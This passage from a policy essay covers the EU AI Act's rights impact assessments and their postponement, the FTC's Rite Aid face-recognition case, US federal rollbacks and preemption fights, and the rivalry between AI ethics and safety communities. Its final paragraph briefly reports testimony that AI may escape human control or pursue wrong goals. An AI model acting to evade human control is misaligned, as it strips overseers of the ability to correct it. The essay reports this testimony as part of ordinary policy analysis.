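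Gill-Pedro reads Article 27 more hopefully. On this reading, the Act fixes providers' duties completely, so member states can add little to them, but sets only a minimum for deployers. The city could consult tenants' groups, publish the whole assessment, or decide not to use the software at all. Gill-Pedro argues that the vendor could not challenge that decision as a barrier to trade, because it resembles the national rules on how shops sell goods that the EU's Court of Justice placed outside free-movement law in 1993. The court has not yet endorsed this analogy, which helps only where an authority wants to do more than the minimum.

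### Cameras, complaints and explanations

The campaign against biometric surveillance was more visible. Reclaim Your Face, a coalition that EDRi helped launch in 2020, wanted to end biometric mass surveillance in public places. Its official petition needed a million signatures to oblige the Commission to respond. It drew fewer than 100,000, but the EU's data-protection authorities also called for a general ban in June 2021. The Commission had proposed to ban only live identification by police, with exceptions, but Parliament voted in 2023 to ban all live identification in public.

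Governments restored the exceptions that let police use live face recognition to search for missing people and for victims of crimes such as abduction, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to find suspects in listed serious crimes. Police normally need prior authorisation from a court or independent authority, and must complete a fundamental rights impact assessment. The rules for searching recorded footage are looser. Campaigners won bans on scraping faces from the internet to build recognition databases and on emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, but not on emotion recognition by police or border guards.

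Rights groups got part of what they wanted on complaints. Any person or organisation may complain to a market surveillance authority about a breach of the Act. Parliament had also voted for a right to take a regulator to court for failing to act, but the final text omits it. Someone seriously harmed by a decision based on a high-risk system may ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. EU data-protection law already entitled people to information about the logic of fully automated decisions, so the new right matters most where an official makes the final decision after seeing a score, as in the housing example.

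### Who deserves the credit

The strongest evidence of influence here is a traceable proposal, one of the three signs used to judge the Blueprint. EDRi and its allies asked for an assessment by deployers when the draft contained none, and Parliament adopted one about a year and a half later. The idea was older, however, and Mantelero traces it to the human rights impact assessments that companies carry out under United Nations principles and to the data protection impact assessment in EU privacy law.

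Legal scholars defended the fundamental rights impact assessment in the negotiations and have since worked on its method. Mantelero (2026) wrote advice on it for EU-funded researchers, *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI*. The Commission published this advice but does not treat it as official guidance. Equality bodies, the national agencies that handle discrimination, gained access to documents that companies and authorities keep under the Act.

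Digital-rights organisations and lawyers mainly ran the European campaign, and they based their arguments more on the Charter than on error rates. The research community around FAccT had a less visible role. Its studies of biased systems gave campaigners examples, and some European scholars belong to both groups. Its best-known intervention, in April 2023, concerned another part of the law. The AI Now Institute, Timnit Gebru and others urged the EU not to exempt general-purpose AI, the kind of model behind ChatGPT.

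Existing law and a Dutch scandal pushed in the same direction. In February 2020 a court in The Hague struck down SyRI, a system that combined government data to flag possible welfare fraud, because it violated the right to private life. Meanwhile, it emerged that the Dutch tax authority had wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare-benefit fraud and demanded ruinous repayments. The Dutch government resigned over the affair in January 2021. Amnesty International's 2021 report *Xenophobic Machines* described how a self-learning model had treated foreign nationality as a risk factor, and how officials reviewing the flagged families did not know why the model had picked them.

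These causes help explain why lawmakers were receptive, but they do not fully explain the assessment. The Charter, the privacy law, the SyRI judgment and the scandal all came before April 2021, when the Commission published a draft without it. The main change between that draft and Parliament's vote was the campaign, along with two more years of publicity for the Dutch case. This is fairly good evidence that the campaign mattered, though Parliament often adds rights provisions to the Commission's drafts and might have added some form of assessment anyway.

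### Too weak or too heavy

Amnesty concluded that lawmakers had put industry and police ahead of people's rights. It objected to the exceptions for face recognition, to weaker protection for migrants and asylum seekers, and to the freedom of European companies to export systems that the EU bans at home. Gill-Pedro notes that the European Disability Forum criticised the Act for not requiring meaningful engagement with the people concerned. The complaint about migrants is the hardest to answer, because border agencies make some of the most serious decisions the Act covers, the people affected have little means of contesting them, and the public cannot see those agencies' entries in the EU database.

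Governments and firms complained instead that the rules were too strict. During the negotiations, several governments wanted more freedom for their police. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the Act's main duties. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems, and that a delay does not fix this.

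The firms had a good point about timing, because the European standards bodies were late and providers faced legal requirements without detailed specifications for meeting them. That argument is much weaker for Article 27, under which mostly public bodies must answer six questions about their own plans, but the same amendment postponed both Article 27 and the requirements on providers.

### The Digital Omnibus and what applies in December 2026

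The amendment began on 19 November 2025 with the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It became law as the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) and entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most high-risk duties were due to start. Lawmakers blamed late standards, slow appointment of national regulators and heavier costs than expected. The position is now as follows:

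| Provision | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Eight original bans, including the biometric ones | In effect since 2 February 2025 |
| New ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | In effect since 2 December 2026 |
| Right to complain to a regulator | In effect since 2 August 2026 |
| Duties for Annex III systems, including the assessment | Postponed from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 |
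| Duties for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | Postponed to 2 August 2028 |
| Older high-risk systems meant for public authorities | Must comply by 2 August 2030 |

The Omnibus left the right to an explanation on schedule but postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, so a rejected applicant can hardly use the right yet.

The delay may exempt some systems permanently. The high-risk rules apply to a system already on the market only if its design later changes significantly, and the 2030 deadline for older systems covers only those intended for public authorities. A bank that introduces a credit-scoring system in November 2027 and never significantly changes its design could therefore stay outside the high-risk rules indefinitely. Under the old timetable, the same system would have had to comply from the start.

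Other changes to rights protections were smaller and did not all go one way:

- A deployer may now reuse or cross-refer to parts of its data protection impact assessment. The original wording, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27* reproduces, required the new assessment to "complement" the old one. The city in the example must still do both.
- Equality bodies must request documents through the market surveillance authority, which has to obtain them if necessary. They keep any direct powers they have under other laws.
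- Vendors that declare a listed system not to be high-risk must still register it, although the Commission had proposed to drop this duty. They no longer have to include a summary of their reasons.
- Deployers, and providers of other AI systems, may now process sensitive data such as ethnicity where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Missing data of this kind undermined many of New York's audits. The new provision permits such tests but does not require them.

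The template for the fundamental rights impact assessment is still a draft. The AI Office developed it with the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, an official body that had recently interviewed developers, vendors and users of high-risk AI (Riehle, 2026, *Assessing Fundamental Rights Risks in High-Risk AI Systems*). On 16 November 2026, the European Commission invited comments on the draft until 15 January 2027 and asked for deployers willing to test it on their own systems (*Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*). In October, Catalonia's data-protection authority had already released free software that rates each affected right on four risk indicators (Rijo, 2026, *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights*).

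In a press release, *AI Act* (2026), the European Parliament presented the Omnibus as a way to help companies while keeping the law's main provisions, but rights groups saw it as a retreat. More than 100 organisations had opposed the wider deregulation package, which also covers privacy law, before the Commission published it. Stan (2026) reports in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* that by July 2026 digital-rights groups were complaining that the deregulation drive went too far, while industry complained that it was too slow.

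The groups have since turned to enforcement, and in November they urged EU leaders to apply the Act in full, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). They also have a formal role in the Act's Advisory Forum, which gives the Commission outside advice. On 16 November the forum elected Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, a digital-rights organisation, as one of two co-chairs. The other is an executive at a Portuguese AI company.

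## FTC enforcement and the shift in influence after 2023

Congress has never given the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) a general AI law to enforce, so the agency's lawyers relied on the FTC Act of 1914. In December 2023 they used it to bring the agency's first case over a biased algorithm, against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid. Less than three years later, under new leadership, the FTC was citing the same law as a reason to override state rules on algorithmic discrimination.

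### Policing AI without an AI law

Section 5 of the FTC Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce, whatever technology a company uses. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably (Antitrust magazine, 2017). To prove that a practice is unfair, the FTC must show that it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. The FTC does not have to show that the company made a false statement. In the agency's view, very severe harm to a few people can be substantial, which matters for a face-matching system that causes only a few shoppers to be searched.

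The FTC can seek injunctions and, in some cases, restitution or civil penalties, but it generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of Section 5. Its most distinctive remedy in AI cases is algorithmic disgorgement, an order to delete models or algorithms that a company built from data it obtained or used unlawfully. According to Winters (2024), in *FTC's Strong Rite Aid Enforcement Order Is a Warning to Companies*, the aim is to stop businesses from continuing to profit from such models. A company that had to delete only the data could keep the trained model, which may be worth more.

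In January 2021 the FTC alleged that Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app, had misled users about face recognition and kept the photos of people who had deactivated their accounts. The settlement, which became final that May, required Everalbum to delete those photos and the models and algorithms it had developed from users' pictures. According to MediaPost's *Everalbum Will Delete Facial Recognition Data To Settle FTC Complaint*, Commissioner Rohit Chopra called this "an important course correction" because the FTC had previously let violators keep their algorithms. The case was about deception, so the FTC did not have to show that the software was inaccurate or biased.

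### The advisers from AI Now

Lina Khan became chair of the FTC in June 2021. That November the FTC announced that Meredith Whittaker, Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West, all from the AI Now Institute, would advise her on AI as part of an "informal AI Strategy Group". Kak had recently worked on the regulation of biometrics. Bloomberg Law's *FTC Chair Khan Brings on AI Policy Advice From NYU Researchers* (2021) described the appointments as a likely sign that the FTC would give face recognition more attention.

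The appointments show that Khan wanted the community's advice, but not that the advice decided any case. The Everalbum settlement came ten months before the three arrived, so they did not invent disgorgement. They had also left before the FTC sued Rite Aid. Whittaker became president of the messaging service Signal in September 2022, and Kak and Myers West were back running AI Now by spring 2023. The three may have helped during the investigation, but the FTC credited five staff attorneys and none of the advisers when it announced the case.

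Alvaro Bedoya is a stronger link between the AI ethics community and the FTC. Before he became a commissioner in 2022, he founded a privacy centre at Georgetown University's law school and co-wrote *The Perpetual Line-Up* (2016), a study of police face recognition that warned of racial bias. He voted to bring the Rite Aid case and wrote a statement on what it meant for other companies.

### Rite Aid

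From October 2012 to July 2020, Rite Aid used face recognition in hundreds of stores to spot people it suspected of shoplifting or other crimes. The FTC (2023) described the system in its complaint:

1. Staff added "persons of interest" to a watchlist, often using a still from a security camera or a phone photo. Rite Aid trained them to "push for as many enrollments as possible", and the list grew to at least tens of thousands of people.
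2. Cameras captured the faces of customers, and software compared them with the watchlist and gave possible matches a confidence score.
3. If a score passed a threshold that Rite Aid had chosen with its vendors, employees received an alert on their phones with both pictures and an instruction. They generally did not see the score.
4. For most people on the list, the instruction was to approach them, ask them to leave, and call the police if they refused.

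A long watchlist makes false matches likely even with accurate software. Suppose the list has 20,000 faces and the software wrongly matches one in a million pairs of photos of different people. Each customer who isn't on the list then has about a 2 percent chance of setting off an alert, so a store with 1,000 such customers a day would get about 20 false alerts. At Rite Aid, one picture that staff in the Bronx added in May 2020 produced more than 1,000 alerts by July, over 99 percent of them in or near Los Angeles.

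Rite Aid did not test the software before using it, or ask either vendor for test results. The first vendor's contract disclaimed any responsibility for misidentification. During the pilot, nobody measured how often the system was wrong. A later version let employees mark an alert as a "bad match", but they recorded no outcome for about two-thirds of alerts. An internal presentation in favour of expanding the programme listed only one risk, "media attention and customer acceptance".

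Rite Aid employees stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl because of a false face recognition match. In another case, employees called the police on a Black woman after the software matched her with a picture they described as "a white lady with blonde hair". About 80 percent of Rite Aid's stores were in areas where white people were the largest group, but about 60 percent of the stores with face recognition were in areas where they were not. Alerts with low confidence scores were more likely to be false matches, and alerts had low scores more often in areas where Black or Asian people were the largest group and when the name on the watchlist was typically female.

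The FTC therefore had direct evidence of error but mostly indirect evidence of bias. A neighbourhood's racial makeup does not establish the race of a particular customer, and Rite Aid had not kept the records needed to calculate a false-match rate for each group. The FTC also noted that many face-recognition products produce more false matches for Black and Asian people. It cited no study, but the National Institute of Standards and Technology had reported that pattern in 2019 in tests of face matching, whereas Gender Shades had tested gender classification.

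The complaint supports the three parts of the unfairness test unevenly:

| Part of the test | The FTC's allegations |
|---|---|
| Substantial injury | Staff followed, searched and ejected innocent customers, accused them in public or called the police |
| Consumers could not reasonably avoid it | Rite Aid did not tell customers about the system and told staff not to reveal it |
| Benefits did not outweigh it | One sentence asserting this, with no estimate of the thefts prevented |

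Rite Aid settled, agreeing not to use face recognition for surveillance for five years, to delete the pictures and any algorithms derived from them, and to tell companies that had received them to do the same. Before using any other biometric surveillance, it would have to assess the risk of false matches, including how that risk differed by race, sex, age and disability, and it would have to stop if it could not control the risks. The Blueprint had recommended much the same steps a year earlier, though they were also becoming standard advice elsewhere. Rite Aid paid nothing, and WilmerHale's *FTC Announces Groundbreaking Action Against Rite Aid for Unfair Use of AI* suggests this was because the company was bankrupt.

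In his statement, Bedoya called the order "a baseline for what a comprehensive algorithmic fairness program should look like". He named résumé screening, advertising and pricing as areas with similar problems, according to Morrison Foerster's *The FTC Brings Algorithmic Bias into Sharp Focus*. But the order bound only Rite Aid, and no court ruled on whether biased software is "unfair" under Section 5. Rite Aid disagreed with the allegations, TribLive reported. Three months before the order, a federal judge in Texas had ruled that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau could not treat discrimination as unfair under a similarly worded law. The FTC's case might have survived that objection, because it formally charged Rite Aid with ignoring the risk of false matches to anyone. Rite Aid closed its last stores in October 2025, less than halfway through the ban.

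### The federal reversal

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed an order that called for AI "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas" and told the budget office to revise its rules for federal agencies.

The new memo, M-25-21 of April 2025, kept more of its predecessor than the rhetoric suggested. Agencies must still test "high-impact" AI before using it, assess and monitor its effects, provide human oversight, and let people appeal. Impact assessments must still cover civil rights and privacy. But the budget office dropped the parts closest to the fairness researchers' own work, which were the separate duties to look for disparities between groups, notify people of adverse decisions, and offer an opt-out.

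On 23 April 2025 Trump targeted the legal doctrine itself with Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible and directed agencies to give such cases low priority. The administration argued that the doctrine presumes discrimination wherever outcomes differ and so pushes employers to make decisions by race to protect themselves. Civil-rights groups replied that it exposes unjustified barriers even when nobody admits to intending them. This reply is particularly strong for software, because a program has no intent that could be proved.

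The order could not repeal the doctrine, which Congress wrote into employment law in 1991, so rejected applicants can still sue. But it led the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, their main ally in government, to stop pursuing such complaints that September. Charlotte Burrows, who used to chair the commission, now appeals to employers directly. In *Our Tech, Our Future*, written with Akinwumi and other colleagues, she urges employers to test hiring tools on their own data and cites a paper from the 2026 FAccT conference on employers' reliance on the same few systems.

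Trump dismissed Bedoya and the FTC's other Democratic commissioner in March 2025. The agency still pursued companies that lied about their AI products, but it appears to have brought no new case like the one against Rite Aid. In December 2025 it cancelled a 2024 settlement with Rytr, a writing tool that could produce fake reviews, saying the order burdened innovation.

### Who can override the states

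As federal agencies retreated, state law mattered more, and the administration tried to limit it too. Trump said the country needed one federal standard "instead of a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes" (Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). Companies do face costs if every state defines a high-risk system differently. Axios' *What Trump could do next on state AI laws* (2025) reported that two early attempts to limit state law failed in Congress, and Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) traces what the executive branch did next.

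| Date | Attempt to preempt state AI laws | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Ban on most state AI laws in the budget bill | Senators removed it by 99 votes to 1 |
| December 2025 | Similar provision for the defence bill | Left out of the final text |
| December 2025 | Executive Order 14365, which set up a task force to sue states and threatened some of their broadband funding | No court ruling yet |
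| March 2026 | White House framework asking Congress for a "minimally burdensome" national standard | Not law |
| July 2026 | FTC statement that federal law overrides some state AI laws | Still a proposal |
| 2026 | FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill | Sponsors rewriting it |

The December order singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which it said might force AI models to produce false results. It directed the FTC to explain when state laws that make companies alter truthful outputs conflict with the federal ban on deception. In response, the FTC proposed a statement that a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme".

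The mathematical findings from the COMPAS debate partly support this argument. Where base rates differ, a law requiring equal error rates could make the same score mean different things for different groups. But Colorado's original law required companies to take reasonable care and assess impacts, not to equalise error rates. Requiring a company to correct its hiring scores also doesn't necessarily force it to falsify them. If the software learned from biased decisions, correcting it may make it more accurate about who can do the job.

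Alan Butler, who directs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil-liberties group, replied that the president "does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws". EPIC told the FTC that the agency also lacked this authority. EPIC is right that neither an order nor a policy statement can repeal a state law, although a court could still find that a state law conflicts with the FTC Act. Morgan Lewis' *White House AI Framework Puts Federal Preemption at the Center* (2026) points out that the March framework did not change the law either. Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026) reports that the framework would shield developers from lawsuits and that the technology industry praised it.

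### Did the AI safety community displace the ethics community?

Some people in the ethics community blame their loss of influence on another rival, the people warning of future catastrophe, who they say drew politicians' attention away from present harm. The quarrel became public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. The letter cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021), a paper on the harms of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and others. The listed authors agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but objected that it ignored the exploitation of workers and the concentration of power already under way.

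That November the British government held a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries and the EU signed a declaration. The declaration mentioned bias and privacy, but the summit focused on the most powerful models and helped advance new government institutes for testing them. More than 100 civil-society groups and individuals complained beforehand that organisers had marginalised the people most affected by AI.

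The safety community gained attention in 2023, but the ethics community was not yet losing influence. The FTC sued Rite Aid the month after the Bletchley summit, and the Office of Management and Budget issued memo M-24-10 the following March. Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed two days before the summit, served both groups. When Trump revoked it, the safety community also lost, because developers no longer had to report their safety tests. The campaign against disparate impact grew out of a conservative legal argument that is decades older than either community. The change of government therefore explains the federal losses much better than the rivalry does, though it doesn't explain why the EU also postponed its high-risk rules.

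The displacement argument is stronger for new legislation. California enacted a law in September 2025, and New York enacted one that December, requiring developers of the most powerful models to plan for catastrophic risks and report serious incidents. Two weeks after signing California's law, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill to limit automated discipline and firing because he considered it too broad. According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, a bipartisan House draft of June 2026 would have required large developers to address "catastrophic" risks and barred states from regulating model development for three years. By September, lawmakers had become more willing to regulate AI development, McDaniel (2026) reported in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*.

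Even so, preemption has given the two communities a common interest. On the ethics side, the AI Now Institute's *Fight Federal Preemption to Preserve Local and State Authority over AI Regulation* opposes it, while a safety group complained that the June draft did too little about advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The FRONTIER Act may threaten the safety community's state laws more than the ethics community's. It would stop states from adding developer duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports, but would preserve general laws and rules for deployers, including most rules on hiring. One of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, now wants a federal minimum that lets stricter state laws stand. Democrats will control both chambers from January, as *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026) notes, and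 that improves the chances of such a compromise.

### Colorado, California and a hearing in New York

States have continued to regulate AI despite Trump's warning, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). Colorado, however, has retreated. Its 2024 AI Act was the first broad state law against algorithmic discrimination, and covered developers and deployers in areas such as hiring, lending and housing. Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department challenged it in court. Before any judge ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May 2026 that relies mainly on notice. EPIC said the new law removes "many important safety and testing requirements", Broadband Breakfast reported. Federal pressure may have hastened the rewrite but was not its only cause, since Polis had voiced doubts when he signed the original and legislators had postponed it in 2025.

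California has moved the other way. Since October 2025, its civil-rights regulations have made clear that an employer breaks state law if its automated system discriminates, including through unjustified disparate impact. Employers must keep the system's data for four years. They don't have to test for bias, but courts may consider whether they did. New York City requires a bias audit, but its audit law sets no penalty for a bad result. California's approach gives employers a better reason to fix a biased tool, though it depends on applicants discovering the problem and complaining.

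A second set of California rules, from the state's privacy agency, requires many businesses to notify people before using automated technology for significant decisions such as hiring, and to explain its role on request. People can opt out, with some exceptions. Businesses already using such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply. As in New York, the definition of covered technology narrowed during drafting. After businesses objected, the agency limited the rules to technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decisions, so they may not apply to an employer whose managers genuinely review each score.

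On 5 October 2026 the New York City Council heard from both communities. Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, told members he thought it "more likely than not that humanity loses control to these AIs", according to The Chief. Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, warned that AI with the wrong goals could be a greater threat than China's progress in AI. Levine, union leaders and worker advocates also testified.
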